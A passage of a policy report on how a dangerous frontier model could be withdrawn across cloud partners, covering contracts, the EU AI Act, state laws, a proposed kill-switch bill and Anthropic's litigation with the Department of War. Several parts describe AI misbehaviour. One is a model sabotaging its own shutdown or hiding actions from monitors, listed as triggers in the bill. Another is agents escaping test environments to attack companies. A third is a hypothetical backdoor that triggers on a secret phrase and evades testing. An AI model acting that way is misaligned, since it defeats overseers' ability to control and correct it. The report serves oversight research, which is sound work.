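The duty to support subscribers for 90 days has the same effect. However, a sentence at the end of the seller terms' clause on taxes releases both sides from any obligation that would break the law. A developer under a government order could rely on that sentence. The terms contain no similar exception for a danger the developer discovers itself, unless "if applicable" can be read to cover it.

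The same document could give a reluctant cloud company another argument for keeping a model available. Sellers grant AWS a worldwide licence to reproduce their products and make them available to subscribers, and the section containing that licence stays in force after a product is removed. AWS probably wrote this to protect existing subscribers from sellers who disappear, but read literally, it would also let AWS keep supplying a product that the seller wanted removed.

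Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly have negotiated agreements that replace much of the standard terms. AWS wrote its seller terms for thousands of software companies, and a developer with billions of dollars of sales through Bedrock is unlikely to have accepted them unchanged. If a negotiated agreement doesn't address withdrawal, the standard terms apply by default, and under them service continues.

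Google retires partner models in a similar way. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, Google kept Mistral Nemo, a small model, available to existing customers after deprecating it. Google deprecated Claude 3 Opus on 30 June 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for January 2026. Google's general cloud terms have long provided for twelve months' notice before it discontinues a service, with exceptions for legal duties and material security risks. These procedures sensibly give customers time to move their software off an old model, but they are useless for withdrawing a dangerous one.

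On Azure, a developer needs a contractual right to make Microsoft stop running a model only if Microsoft is the one running it. Anthropic itself runs Claude in Foundry under both hosting options, so it doesn't need that right. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models under a licence that works quite differently from a marketplace listing.

### A supplier that "may require" AWS to act

Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers let it suspend access to "any portion or all of the Services". It may do so if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", if a customer breaks Anthropic's rules, or if the law forbids the service or would make it much more expensive to provide. It may also suspend access if a supplier suspends something Anthropic needs.

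These grounds don't plainly cover the emergency that worries people most, in which a flaw lets Claude's users break into someone else's servers, such as a hospital's. That is a risk to the hospital, whereas a flaw that let hackers into Claude's own servers would plainly be a risk to the service. Anthropic could suspend each user who broke its rules, but to suspend everyone else it would have to argue that the flaw endangered its service too. That argument would probably succeed, and few customers would contest it. Otherwise, Anthropic could end every customer's contract with 30 days' notice.

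The larger problem is that this contract is between Anthropic and the customer. It protects Anthropic if a customer complains about a suspension, but it doesn't oblige AWS to carry out the suspension. The clause seems to assume that Anthropic runs the service, which isn't the case on Bedrock.

Twelve Labs, which develops models that analyze video, has terms on the same page that fit Bedrock better. It "may require that AWS suspend your access" because of a risk to the service, an attack on it, misuse by the customer, or illegality. It also commits to working with AWS to restore access once the problem is fixed.

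This is the strongest public evidence that a model's developer can compel a cloud company to stop offering the model, though it is indirect. The same contract states that AWS isn't a party to it and has no obligations under it, so Twelve Labs must have a separate agreement with AWS if "require" has its normal meaning. That meaning is plausible because lawyers don't usually tell customers about a power their client lacks, and AWS published the wording on its own site. But Twelve Labs might have used "require" to describe a request that AWS has always granted.

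If a small video company obtained such a right, Anthropic and OpenAI, with far more bargaining power, presumably could too, though this is a guess because nobody has described their negotiations. AWS revoked access to two Claude models when Anthropic asked in June 2026, but that doesn't show whether AWS could have refused.

Other developers on Bedrock divide the roles differently. Cohere, a Canadian developer, agrees to "enable" the cloud company to offer its models, while the cloud company hosts and manages the service and may change the marketplace in ways that affect customers. Stability AI, which makes image generators, can suspend or change its service without notice to "address or prevent an emergency". That wording would cover a danger to outsiders, which Anthropic's may not. Both clauses are addressed to the customer.

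Fine-tuned versions need separate treatment. AWS gives customers "exclusive use" of a model they have customized on Bedrock, and the original developer can't access it. Exclusive use bars anyone else from using the customized model, but it doesn't guarantee that AWS will keep running it. Even so, a customer that has spent months on training would certainly argue that a notice about the original model doesn't cover its customized version.

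### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

AWS offers OpenAI's closed models with OpenAI as the seller. If OpenAI stops selling, AWS may have no other basis for continuing to offer them, apart from the obligations to existing subscribers. Microsoft serves GPT models on Azure under its own licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which covers models and products and runs through 2032. If OpenAI wanted a model withdrawn from Azure, it would be asking Microsoft not to use rights it already holds.

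Microsoft and OpenAI described the licence in a joint statement in October 2025. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after OpenAI reached AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end earlier, in 2030 or when an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. Under the statement, those research rights did not cover model weights or inference code, so the earlier end date did not affect Microsoft's rights to either. Microsoft needs both to run a model without OpenAI's help.

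Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive in April 2026, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to other companies, but Microsoft's rights to use its own copies did not change. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that the licence still runs through 2032.

The other main changes were financial. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* explains that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but with a cap on the total. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes to mean that the clause ending them at AGI is gone. Under the old terms, verified AGI would have changed some payments and research rights, but it would not have obliged Microsoft to take a model offline.

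The terms announced in October 2025 and those reported in April 2026 don't give OpenAI a right to recall a model from Azure, set a deadline for Microsoft to act, or establish a joint emergency procedure. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI can only ask Microsoft to stop offering a model. This is weak evidence that the contract lacks such provisions, since a summary written for investors and customers wouldn't normally include them, and "appropriate safety guardrails" might well refer to one.

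OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, with Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024 and said the board did nothing to prevent a wider release after it learned of the tests. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model, but Microsoft later acknowledged that they had included an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting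 in which nobody had mentioned the test.

The test was small, and the companies have renegotiated their relationship more than once since then, but Microsoft did put a model in front of users before the agreed review was complete. Because Microsoft had a working copy, the approval rule could prevent early release only if Microsoft's staff followed it. A contractual duty to withdraw a model would also depend on their compliance.

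### Going to court takes days

If a developer has a right to make a partner stop offering the model and the partner refuses, the developer can claim damages for breach of contract. But damages come long after the breach and don't shut the model down. To force a shutdown, the developer needs an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

Commercial contracts often require other steps before formal proceedings. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers give the two sides 45 days to settle a dispute informally before either can start arbitration, but they let either side seek "equitable relief", which includes injunctions, without waiting. An agreement between a developer and a cloud company probably has a similar exception, since lawyers routinely include one.

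In a US federal court, the fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within a day or so, sometimes within hours, and in extreme cases without first hearing the other side. An order granted that way normally lasts up to 14 days, after which the developer needs a preliminary injunction. Some arbitration bodies also appoint emergency arbitrators, usually within a day, but the developer must still go to court if the other party ignores the arbitrator's order.

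The developer would have to show four things:

1. It is likely to win the underlying case.
2. It will suffer harm that money can't repair.
3. The balance of hardship favours it.
4. An order would serve the public interest.

If Microsoft's licence has no recall provision, OpenAI can't show that Microsoft is breaching it by keeping the model available, however dangerous the model is. A developer might argue that the partner is infringing its copyright or misusing its trade secrets. Both claims fail if the partner has a valid licence, and it's unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

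The public interest could favour either side. The developer would describe the attacks the model makes possible. The cloud company would describe the hospitals and banks that rely on the model, and might ask why the developer had recently called it safe enough to sell. The developer would have to answer by explaining the flaw in detail, preferably in a sealed filing, because attackers would learn what to try from a public one.

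In the invented example with four channels, Cloud C needed 435 minutes to stop, including 240 to decide. If Cloud C refused and a court took 48 hours to order it to comply, the total would rise to 3,075 minutes, a little over 51 hours. This assumes that the judge acts quickly and Cloud C obeys at once. By then, the developer's own service would have been off for two days, giving its customers time to move to Cloud C.

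The dispute over Amazon's deal with OpenAI gives some idea of how large companies handle such conflicts. Microsoft took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft, and renegotiating took about two months, which is quick for a disagreement of that size. All three companies would have moved faster if anyone had been in danger.

A contract could save some time in court if the cloud company agreed in advance that refusing the developer's request would cause irreparable harm and that it wouldn't oppose a court order. But such a clause would be most useful before anyone went to court, because a clear obligation lets the cloud company's lawyer on night duty approve the request without consulting the board.

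### Why a partner might agree, or stall

Legal risk gives a cloud company a strong reason to comply. Before the developer warns it, the company can plausibly treat a model's flaws as the developer's responsibility. If it keeps selling the model after a written warning that the model is dangerous, anyone harmed can use that warning as evidence in court. The company's customer contracts limit what customers can claim, but they don't bind third parties whose systems were attacked with the model's help. Stopping sales carries much less legal risk, given how little AWS's customers can recover for lost access.

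The distribution fees at stake are also relatively small. Reuters' estimate of $351 million for 2025 comes to a little under $1 million a day, shared between Amazon and Google and covering all Claude models. Anthropic's own share of those sales was about $5 million a day. The current figures are surely higher, but the proportions suggest that a developer requesting a stop would lose several times as much as the clouds. The clouds would also keep part of the business, because some customers would switch to another model in the same catalogue.

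On Azure, the proportions are reversed for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's resale revenue in April 2026. If Microsoft withdrew a GPT model, it would lose the revenue from Azure sales, while OpenAI would lose no direct income from them. Microsoft might reasonably suspect that a request to withdraw a model from Azure was partly commercially motivated, especially if OpenAI were slow to withdraw it elsewhere.

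A developer's best informal threat is to withhold its next model. AWS wants the next Claude on Bedrock as soon as possible, and a reputation for ignoring safety requests could make it harder to get. The threat is much weaker against Microsoft, whose licence covers OpenAI's models through 2032. OpenAI could still put pressure on Microsoft in other ways, such as giving less help with new releases, but it would need a good legal reason to refuse Microsoft a model outright.

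Investments further complicate the partner's decision. Amazon holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was most recently valued at $965 billion and that Amazon and Google stood to gain most from its listing. A sudden withdrawal can lower the value of such a stake, but a disaster caused by the model would lower it far more.

A cloud partner has good reasons to stop serving the model at once if it believes the danger is real, but some reason to wait if it suspects a false alarm. In the first hour it may not be able to tell which is the case. Customers will be asking why their software has broken, and the developer may not yet understand the flaw. A contractual duty to stop first and dispute the demand later would spare the partner that judgement. The developer could make this duty easier to accept by promising to pay any resulting customer claims.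 Twelve Labs' terms suggest such a duty, but no public document confirms one for Claude or GPT.

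## What laws and company commitments require

No public contract confirms that a cloud company has a duty to stop serving a model, but a law could create one. It could order the cloud company to stop, or it could order the developer to get the model removed from its partners' machines. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. California's law requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. New York's law will probably be similar. A bill in the US Congress would require developers to be able to shut a model down, and its wording might also cover cloud companies.

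### The EU can order a model off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Only the Commission enforces these rules (JD Supra, *The EU AI Act*), so a developer doesn't have to deal with 27 national authorities.

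The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The sales figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply turnover of about $4.6 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine based on that year would be roughly $138 million.

Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission would normally take several other steps. It can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if needed. Its AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. None of these steps is strictly required, because Article 93 makes an evaluation a condition only for requests to reduce a risk. A request to withdraw has to be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would still expect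 to see evidence.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the European Commission to order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that somebody has infringed the Act.

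The second condition could be hard to meet. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and releases it, and a month later a hacker finds a way around its safeguards. The model is now dangerous, but the developer may not have broken any rule. The Commission would have to argue that the safeguards had been inadequate from the start, or use Article 93 instead. Article 93 doesn't set a deadline for compliance, so the Commission would have to include one in its request.

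### Whether one order reaches every platform

The Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude, including on Bedrock, where AWS runs the model but sells it under Anthropic's name. A "downstream provider" is a company that builds an AI system around a model, as Quora did with Poe. The downstream provider is responsible for its own system, but a request to withdraw the model would go to Anthropic.

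A cloud catalogue doesn't fit either definition well. The Act's category of "distributors" doesn't clearly cover AWS either, because it is limited to companies that supply AI systems, and the Act treats a model on its own as something different. The Commission therefore has no obvious way to address an Article 93 request about Claude to AWS.

A Commission request to Anthropic would still cover sales through AWS. According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, "making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Selling Claude to a bank in Frankfurt through Bedrock fits that definition. Anthropic would have a legal duty to end a service that it cannot technically end itself, so it would have to ask AWS to do so.

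AWS would very probably agree to a withdrawal. Its customer terms allow a quick withdrawal to comply with the law, and few companies would want to cause a supplier to defy the Commission. If AWS refused, Anthropic could argue that it shouldn't be fined for something it couldn't control. The Commission might answer that Anthropic chose to sell through a channel it couldn't close. No one has tested either argument.

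OpenAI would be in a weaker position on Azure, because Microsoft serves GPT models under its own licence and there is no public evidence that OpenAI can recall them. Google's case is the simplest, because it would receive any request about Gemini and also runs the model.

The Act's definitions of "withdraw" and "recall" refer to AI systems, so applying them to models takes some interpretation. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. On the most natural reading, a request to withdraw Claude might do little more than delist it, and the Commission would have to request a recall to cut off existing customers. It's unclear whether a recall would also oblige AWS to delete its copy of the weights.

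Even a full recall would apply only in the EU, so AWS could still offer the model to American customers. The Commission's AI Office can act directly against a product when the same company develops both the product and the model, as Google does with the Gemini app. National authorities handle most products that other companies build on a model, so removing the product of a reseller that refuses to cooperate might take a separate case in each country.

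### State laws ask for plans and reports

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

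In July 2025 a committee proposed a weaker version of that duty, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" during a critical incident. The enacted law doesn't require this disclosure, which would have revealed little about partners anyway. A developer could have truthfully answered yes while AWS was running a copy the developer couldn't shut down.

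SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If Anthropic wrote that it would remove a dangerous model from every cloud within eight hours, California could penalize it for taking nine. This gives companies a good reason not to publish a specific deadline. The law defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so AWS has no duties under it for Claude.

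New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The final version doesn't appear to require developers to be able to shut down their models. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, but it's uncertain whether they could include that requirement.

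### The shutdown duty California vetoed

California nearly had such a requirement two years earlier. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training the largest models, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The final bill defined a full shutdown as ceasing to train a model and to run it and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. That limit mattered a great deal to companies that publish their weights, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. It might also have excluded some closed-weight models, since Anthropic could have argued that it didn't control the copy of Claude on Bedrock.

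Another part of the bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that customers used to train or run models under the customers' control. This would have suited a developer renting machines from AWS, but on Bedrock, AWS runs Claude itself. Read literally, the bill covered copies controlled by the developer and copies controlled by a cloud's customer, so it might not have covered a cloud-operated service such as Bedrock.

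An early draft had a wider definition, which covered all copies on computers in a person's custody or control, including computers provided remotely under an agreement. Even that might not have covered Bedrock, since it still depended on who had custody or control. To cover Bedrock, a law would need to require the developer to secure a right to stop every copy it licenses, or put a separate duty on whoever runs the model.

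Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. He ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring a kill switch. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the recommendations were due by 16 November and could lead to a special legislative session. The order doesn't itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

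### A bill that might cover the clouds

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu (D-California) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas). The bill is not law, but it comes closer than any of the laws above to requiring a stop on every channel.

Companies covered by the bill would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend. After an order, the company would have to keep the weights for investigators, so the bill rules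 out deleting every copy, the most extreme way to stop a model.

A "covered entity" must operate the model or a system that contains it, offer it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting affiliates. AWS clearly meets the first two conditions for Claude on Bedrock. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as "gross revenue". If only the fees that Amazon and Google earned from Claude count, Reuters' estimate for 2025 would put each company below the threshold, though AWS's fees have surely grown since. AWS could well be above the threshold if "gross revenue" means what customers paid, or if every model on Bedrock counts together.

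If AWS qualified as a covered entity, DHS could send the same order to Anthropic, AWS and Google on the same day, and the stop would no longer depend on any contract between them. If AWS didn't qualify, the result would depend on how a regulator read the bill's requirement that a company be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". Claude is Anthropic's technology wherever it runs, so a strict regulator could insist that Anthropic be able to stop it on Bedrock too. Anthropic would then have to obtain that power from AWS or withdraw Claude from Bedrock. A more lenient regulator could read the phrase as covering only Anthropic's own service.

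A company under an order has to notify "each operator or user", so the drafters evidently knew that other companies might run the model. But notifying an operator doesn't compel it to stop. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that would write the rules, could settle in a sentence whether a notified operator must stop running the model.

Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for being unable to shut a model down and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine is more than three times Anthropic's daily revenue from sales through the two clouds in 2025, so a company would have little financial reason to disobey. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override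 state AI laws. If that draft became law, SB 53 might no longer apply.

The American government can use export controls to restrict an AI model, though it didn't design them for that purpose. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export-control law lets the Commerce Department send one company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026, covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is less certain that the law covers models used over the internet, because officials haven't traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. The House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

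### What developers have promised in writing

Developers have made voluntary commitments that go further than the state laws require. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on sale, as necessary, when they no longer consider its systemic risks acceptable.

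All five of those companies signed the code, but each signed as the provider of its own models. Amazon's commitment covers Nova, the model family it develops, not Claude on Bedrock. A refusal would still be awkward, since Amazon would be declining to do for a partner's model what it has promised to do for its own.

Among the companies' own safety frameworks, the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most explicit about withdrawing a model. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" it and offer a less capable model instead. Anthropic was also to document how its models would meet the required standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ, but this requirement concerned protection against misuse and didn't cover how Anthropic would get a partner to stop offering a model.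 Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026 and loosened its commitment to halt when safeguards fall behind, so the older wording is better evidence of what it was once willing to promise than of what it would do now.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, focus on the safeguards required before a release. Neither appears to include a commitment to withdraw a model from partners' platforms, or a deadline for doing so. This omission matters less for Google, because its own cloud serves most Gemini customers. OpenAI now sells through all three clouds, so a commitment covering only its own API would leave many customers with access to the model.

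### Proposals for contracts, drills and contact points

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sets out much of what such a promise would need. It draws on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and describes a range of responses to a model that proves dangerous after release, from limiting certain users or features to shutting the model down. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a trained team with a rehearsed plan, and agree in advance with downstream users that these responses are allowed.

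Selling through Bedrock is hard to reconcile with the first of these recommendations, because AWS controls access there. The framework can still work if some company upstream of the user can cut off access, but the plan must then include that company and name a contact there who can act at night. A drill that covers only Anthropic's own systems would not test the slowest part of the withdrawal.

Parts of the proposal now exist in practice. Anthropic's customer terms already allow sudden suspensions, which is roughly the third recommendation. The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", whose measures would range from slowing a model down to switching users to an earlier version. No public description of a joint drill between a developer and a cloud company appears to exist.

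*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries that secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules, if necessary by cutting customers off. The cloud companies would need to know who their largest customers are and have a channel for reporting to the government. The US Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have finished it.

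The paper mainly considers clouds that rent computers to developers. A cloud that serves the model to users could enforce a stop even more easily, since it already controls the requests. But AWS and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete with it. A government that relied on them to enforce a stop would want to check that they didn't treat a model more harshly because it competes with their own, or more leniently because they profit from it.

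Later work has concentrated on loss of control, in which a model acts against the people running it. RAND researchers argued in 2025 that governments and developers should agree beforehand on how to detect such an event, whom to alert and how to contain it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much stricter rules, points out that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. It adds that governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies' systems at once. The time needed to reach and persuade people makes up the notice and decision terms in the formula for a simultaneous stop. A duty telephone number and a short list of people authorized to act would cut both at almost no cost, without new technology or a new law.

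### The risk that governments misuse the switch

The better a stop mechanism works, the more useful it is to a government that wants to punish a company or suppress a service. Today a government that wants a model removed from every cloud may have to persuade several companies, any of which can object or go to court. If the developer had a single switch, the government would need to persuade only the developer. This is also a risk for foreign customers, since a hospital in Canada could lose its software over a political dispute in Washington.

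Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order "entirely arbitrary" because no formal testing or agreed threshold lay behind it, though it accepted that the most dangerous models probably need government oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the dispute was settled in private letters, which left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had ended it. It warned that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if they expect each disclosure to lead to a recall. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals before lawmakers still leave dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

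The usual reply is that the power already exists, so it makes sense to set rules for its use. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published a proposal for a statutory agency that would review the security of AI models and could apply proportionate remedies. Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism.

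This reply is persuasive about the process, but the AI Kill Switch Act would only partly satisfy it. DHS would have to consult two other officials, report to Congress and verify that the company had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and DHS would have five days to answer. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order. That is right in an emergency, but a company with a good case would lose at least several days of sales.

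The bill's trigger is also loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and a hostile official could fit many ordinary malfunctions into that description. DHS must consult other officials, but they all serve the same president. Requiring an independent technical finding before an order, or within a day or two after it, would make abuse harder without slowing the stop. Congress would also have to limit the Commerce Department's export powers, which the bill leaves untouched. Otherwise an administration could use them to bypass the new process by sending another letter.

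## What sworn statements and courts established about Claude on government networks

In March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another department designated Anthropic a national security risk, partly because officials thought the company might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and its lawyers had to show that it couldn't do this. The lawsuits produced the best public evidence on what a developer can do to a copy of its model that somebody else runs.

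This evidence is stronger than product documentation because witnesses gave it under penalty of perjury, and the government controlled the systems, so it could have contradicted them if they were wrong. But the evidence concerns military networks, and only some of it applies to the clouds where banks and hospitals use Claude.

### A dispute about two uses

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, who access them through its partners' platforms. Anthropic restricted these customers less than ordinary ones, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of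 Americans.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February to drop its two prohibitions. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, each under a different statute, and it challenged them in different courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains.

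The government's technical case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behavior, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Part of his worry came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir, a defense software company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes extensively from the later appeals court opinion, adds that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding.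 Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working". He didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to the use.

Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in military decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. Having to ask permission would seriously inconvenience a commander in a hurry, but the requirement gave Anthropic no means of stopping a commander who didn't call.

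### What Anthropic swore it couldn't do

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in a sworn declaration that Anthropic has no back door or remote kill switch, that its staff can't log in to the department's systems to change or disable a running model, and that it can provide an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, says that Anthropic can't see how anyone uses Claude once it is running on a partner's platform for the department. Anthropic also can't reach the monitoring programs that run alongside the model, such as classifiers, which sort prompts and answers into harmless and suspicious. According to the sworn evidence in the brief, Anthropic can influence the department's use of a model "only prior to operational deployment".

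Anthropic limited these claims to "existing arrangements". The brief does not rule out that a different contract or design might give a developer more access to a copy on a government network.

Anthropic had a strong motive to play down its control, because it expected the full set of government measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It also made the argument, which is hard to answer, that a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract quietly and kept its plan secret, whereas Anthropic argued about the terms in public. But the sworn evidence is convincing because the government stopped contesting it.

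### What the California court found

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in Northern California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She wrote that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment, which assumed Anthropic had back-door access to Claude, and that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access".

"Undisputedly" describes how she reached the finding. Anthropic offered evidence that it couldn't reach a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could. No independent expert examined the systems for her. The government's official record didn't describe, even roughly, what technology would let Anthropic disable Claude during an operation. The finding is probably right, because the government runs the network and wanted to win, so it would normally have produced such evidence if it existed.

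The California court also described how a model gets onto the department's systems. Anthropic provides the model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further part in deploying it. The deployed model is static, so it can't degrade by itself in the way Michael feared. Anthropic can't patch it and has to train a new model to replace it. Before the replacement is used, cloud providers and the department run security tests and evaluate its answers to realistic prompts. Anthropic doesn't supervise these evaluations and can only respond to feedback.

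The court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Two of them give Anthropic much less on Claude Gov:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Also trained by Anthropic, with guardrails suited to classified work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but can't intervene; Anthropic can't see the scores |
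| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | A contractual limit that Anthropic can't enforce technically |

According to the court, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model deployed on these networks. It therefore can't carry out even the mildest of the four levels of stopping, which is refusing new requests.

The government then argued that even without access, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". A developer could in principle train a model to refuse all work after a certain date, or whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Judge Lin pointed out that the government hadn't explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. The tests might well miss them, since a test without the secret phrase wouldn't trigger the refusal.

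Such a trick would be a poor safety measure in any case. The developer would have to build it in before anyone knew what was wrong with the model, and someone would still have to get the phrase to a copy on a network the developer can't enter.

### The customers stopped it themselves

Anthropic's government customers could cut off Claude, and many did within days of Trump's announcement. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, told staff it had blocked access immediately. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that it would suspend all Anthropic models on its USAi service. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week.

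The Department of War gave its own offices up to 180 days to stop using Claude, presumably because people relied on systems that included it and needed time to replace it. The same president's instruction took effect in hours at another agency, which suggests that the time needed depends more on how much people rely on the model than on how technically difficult it is to block.

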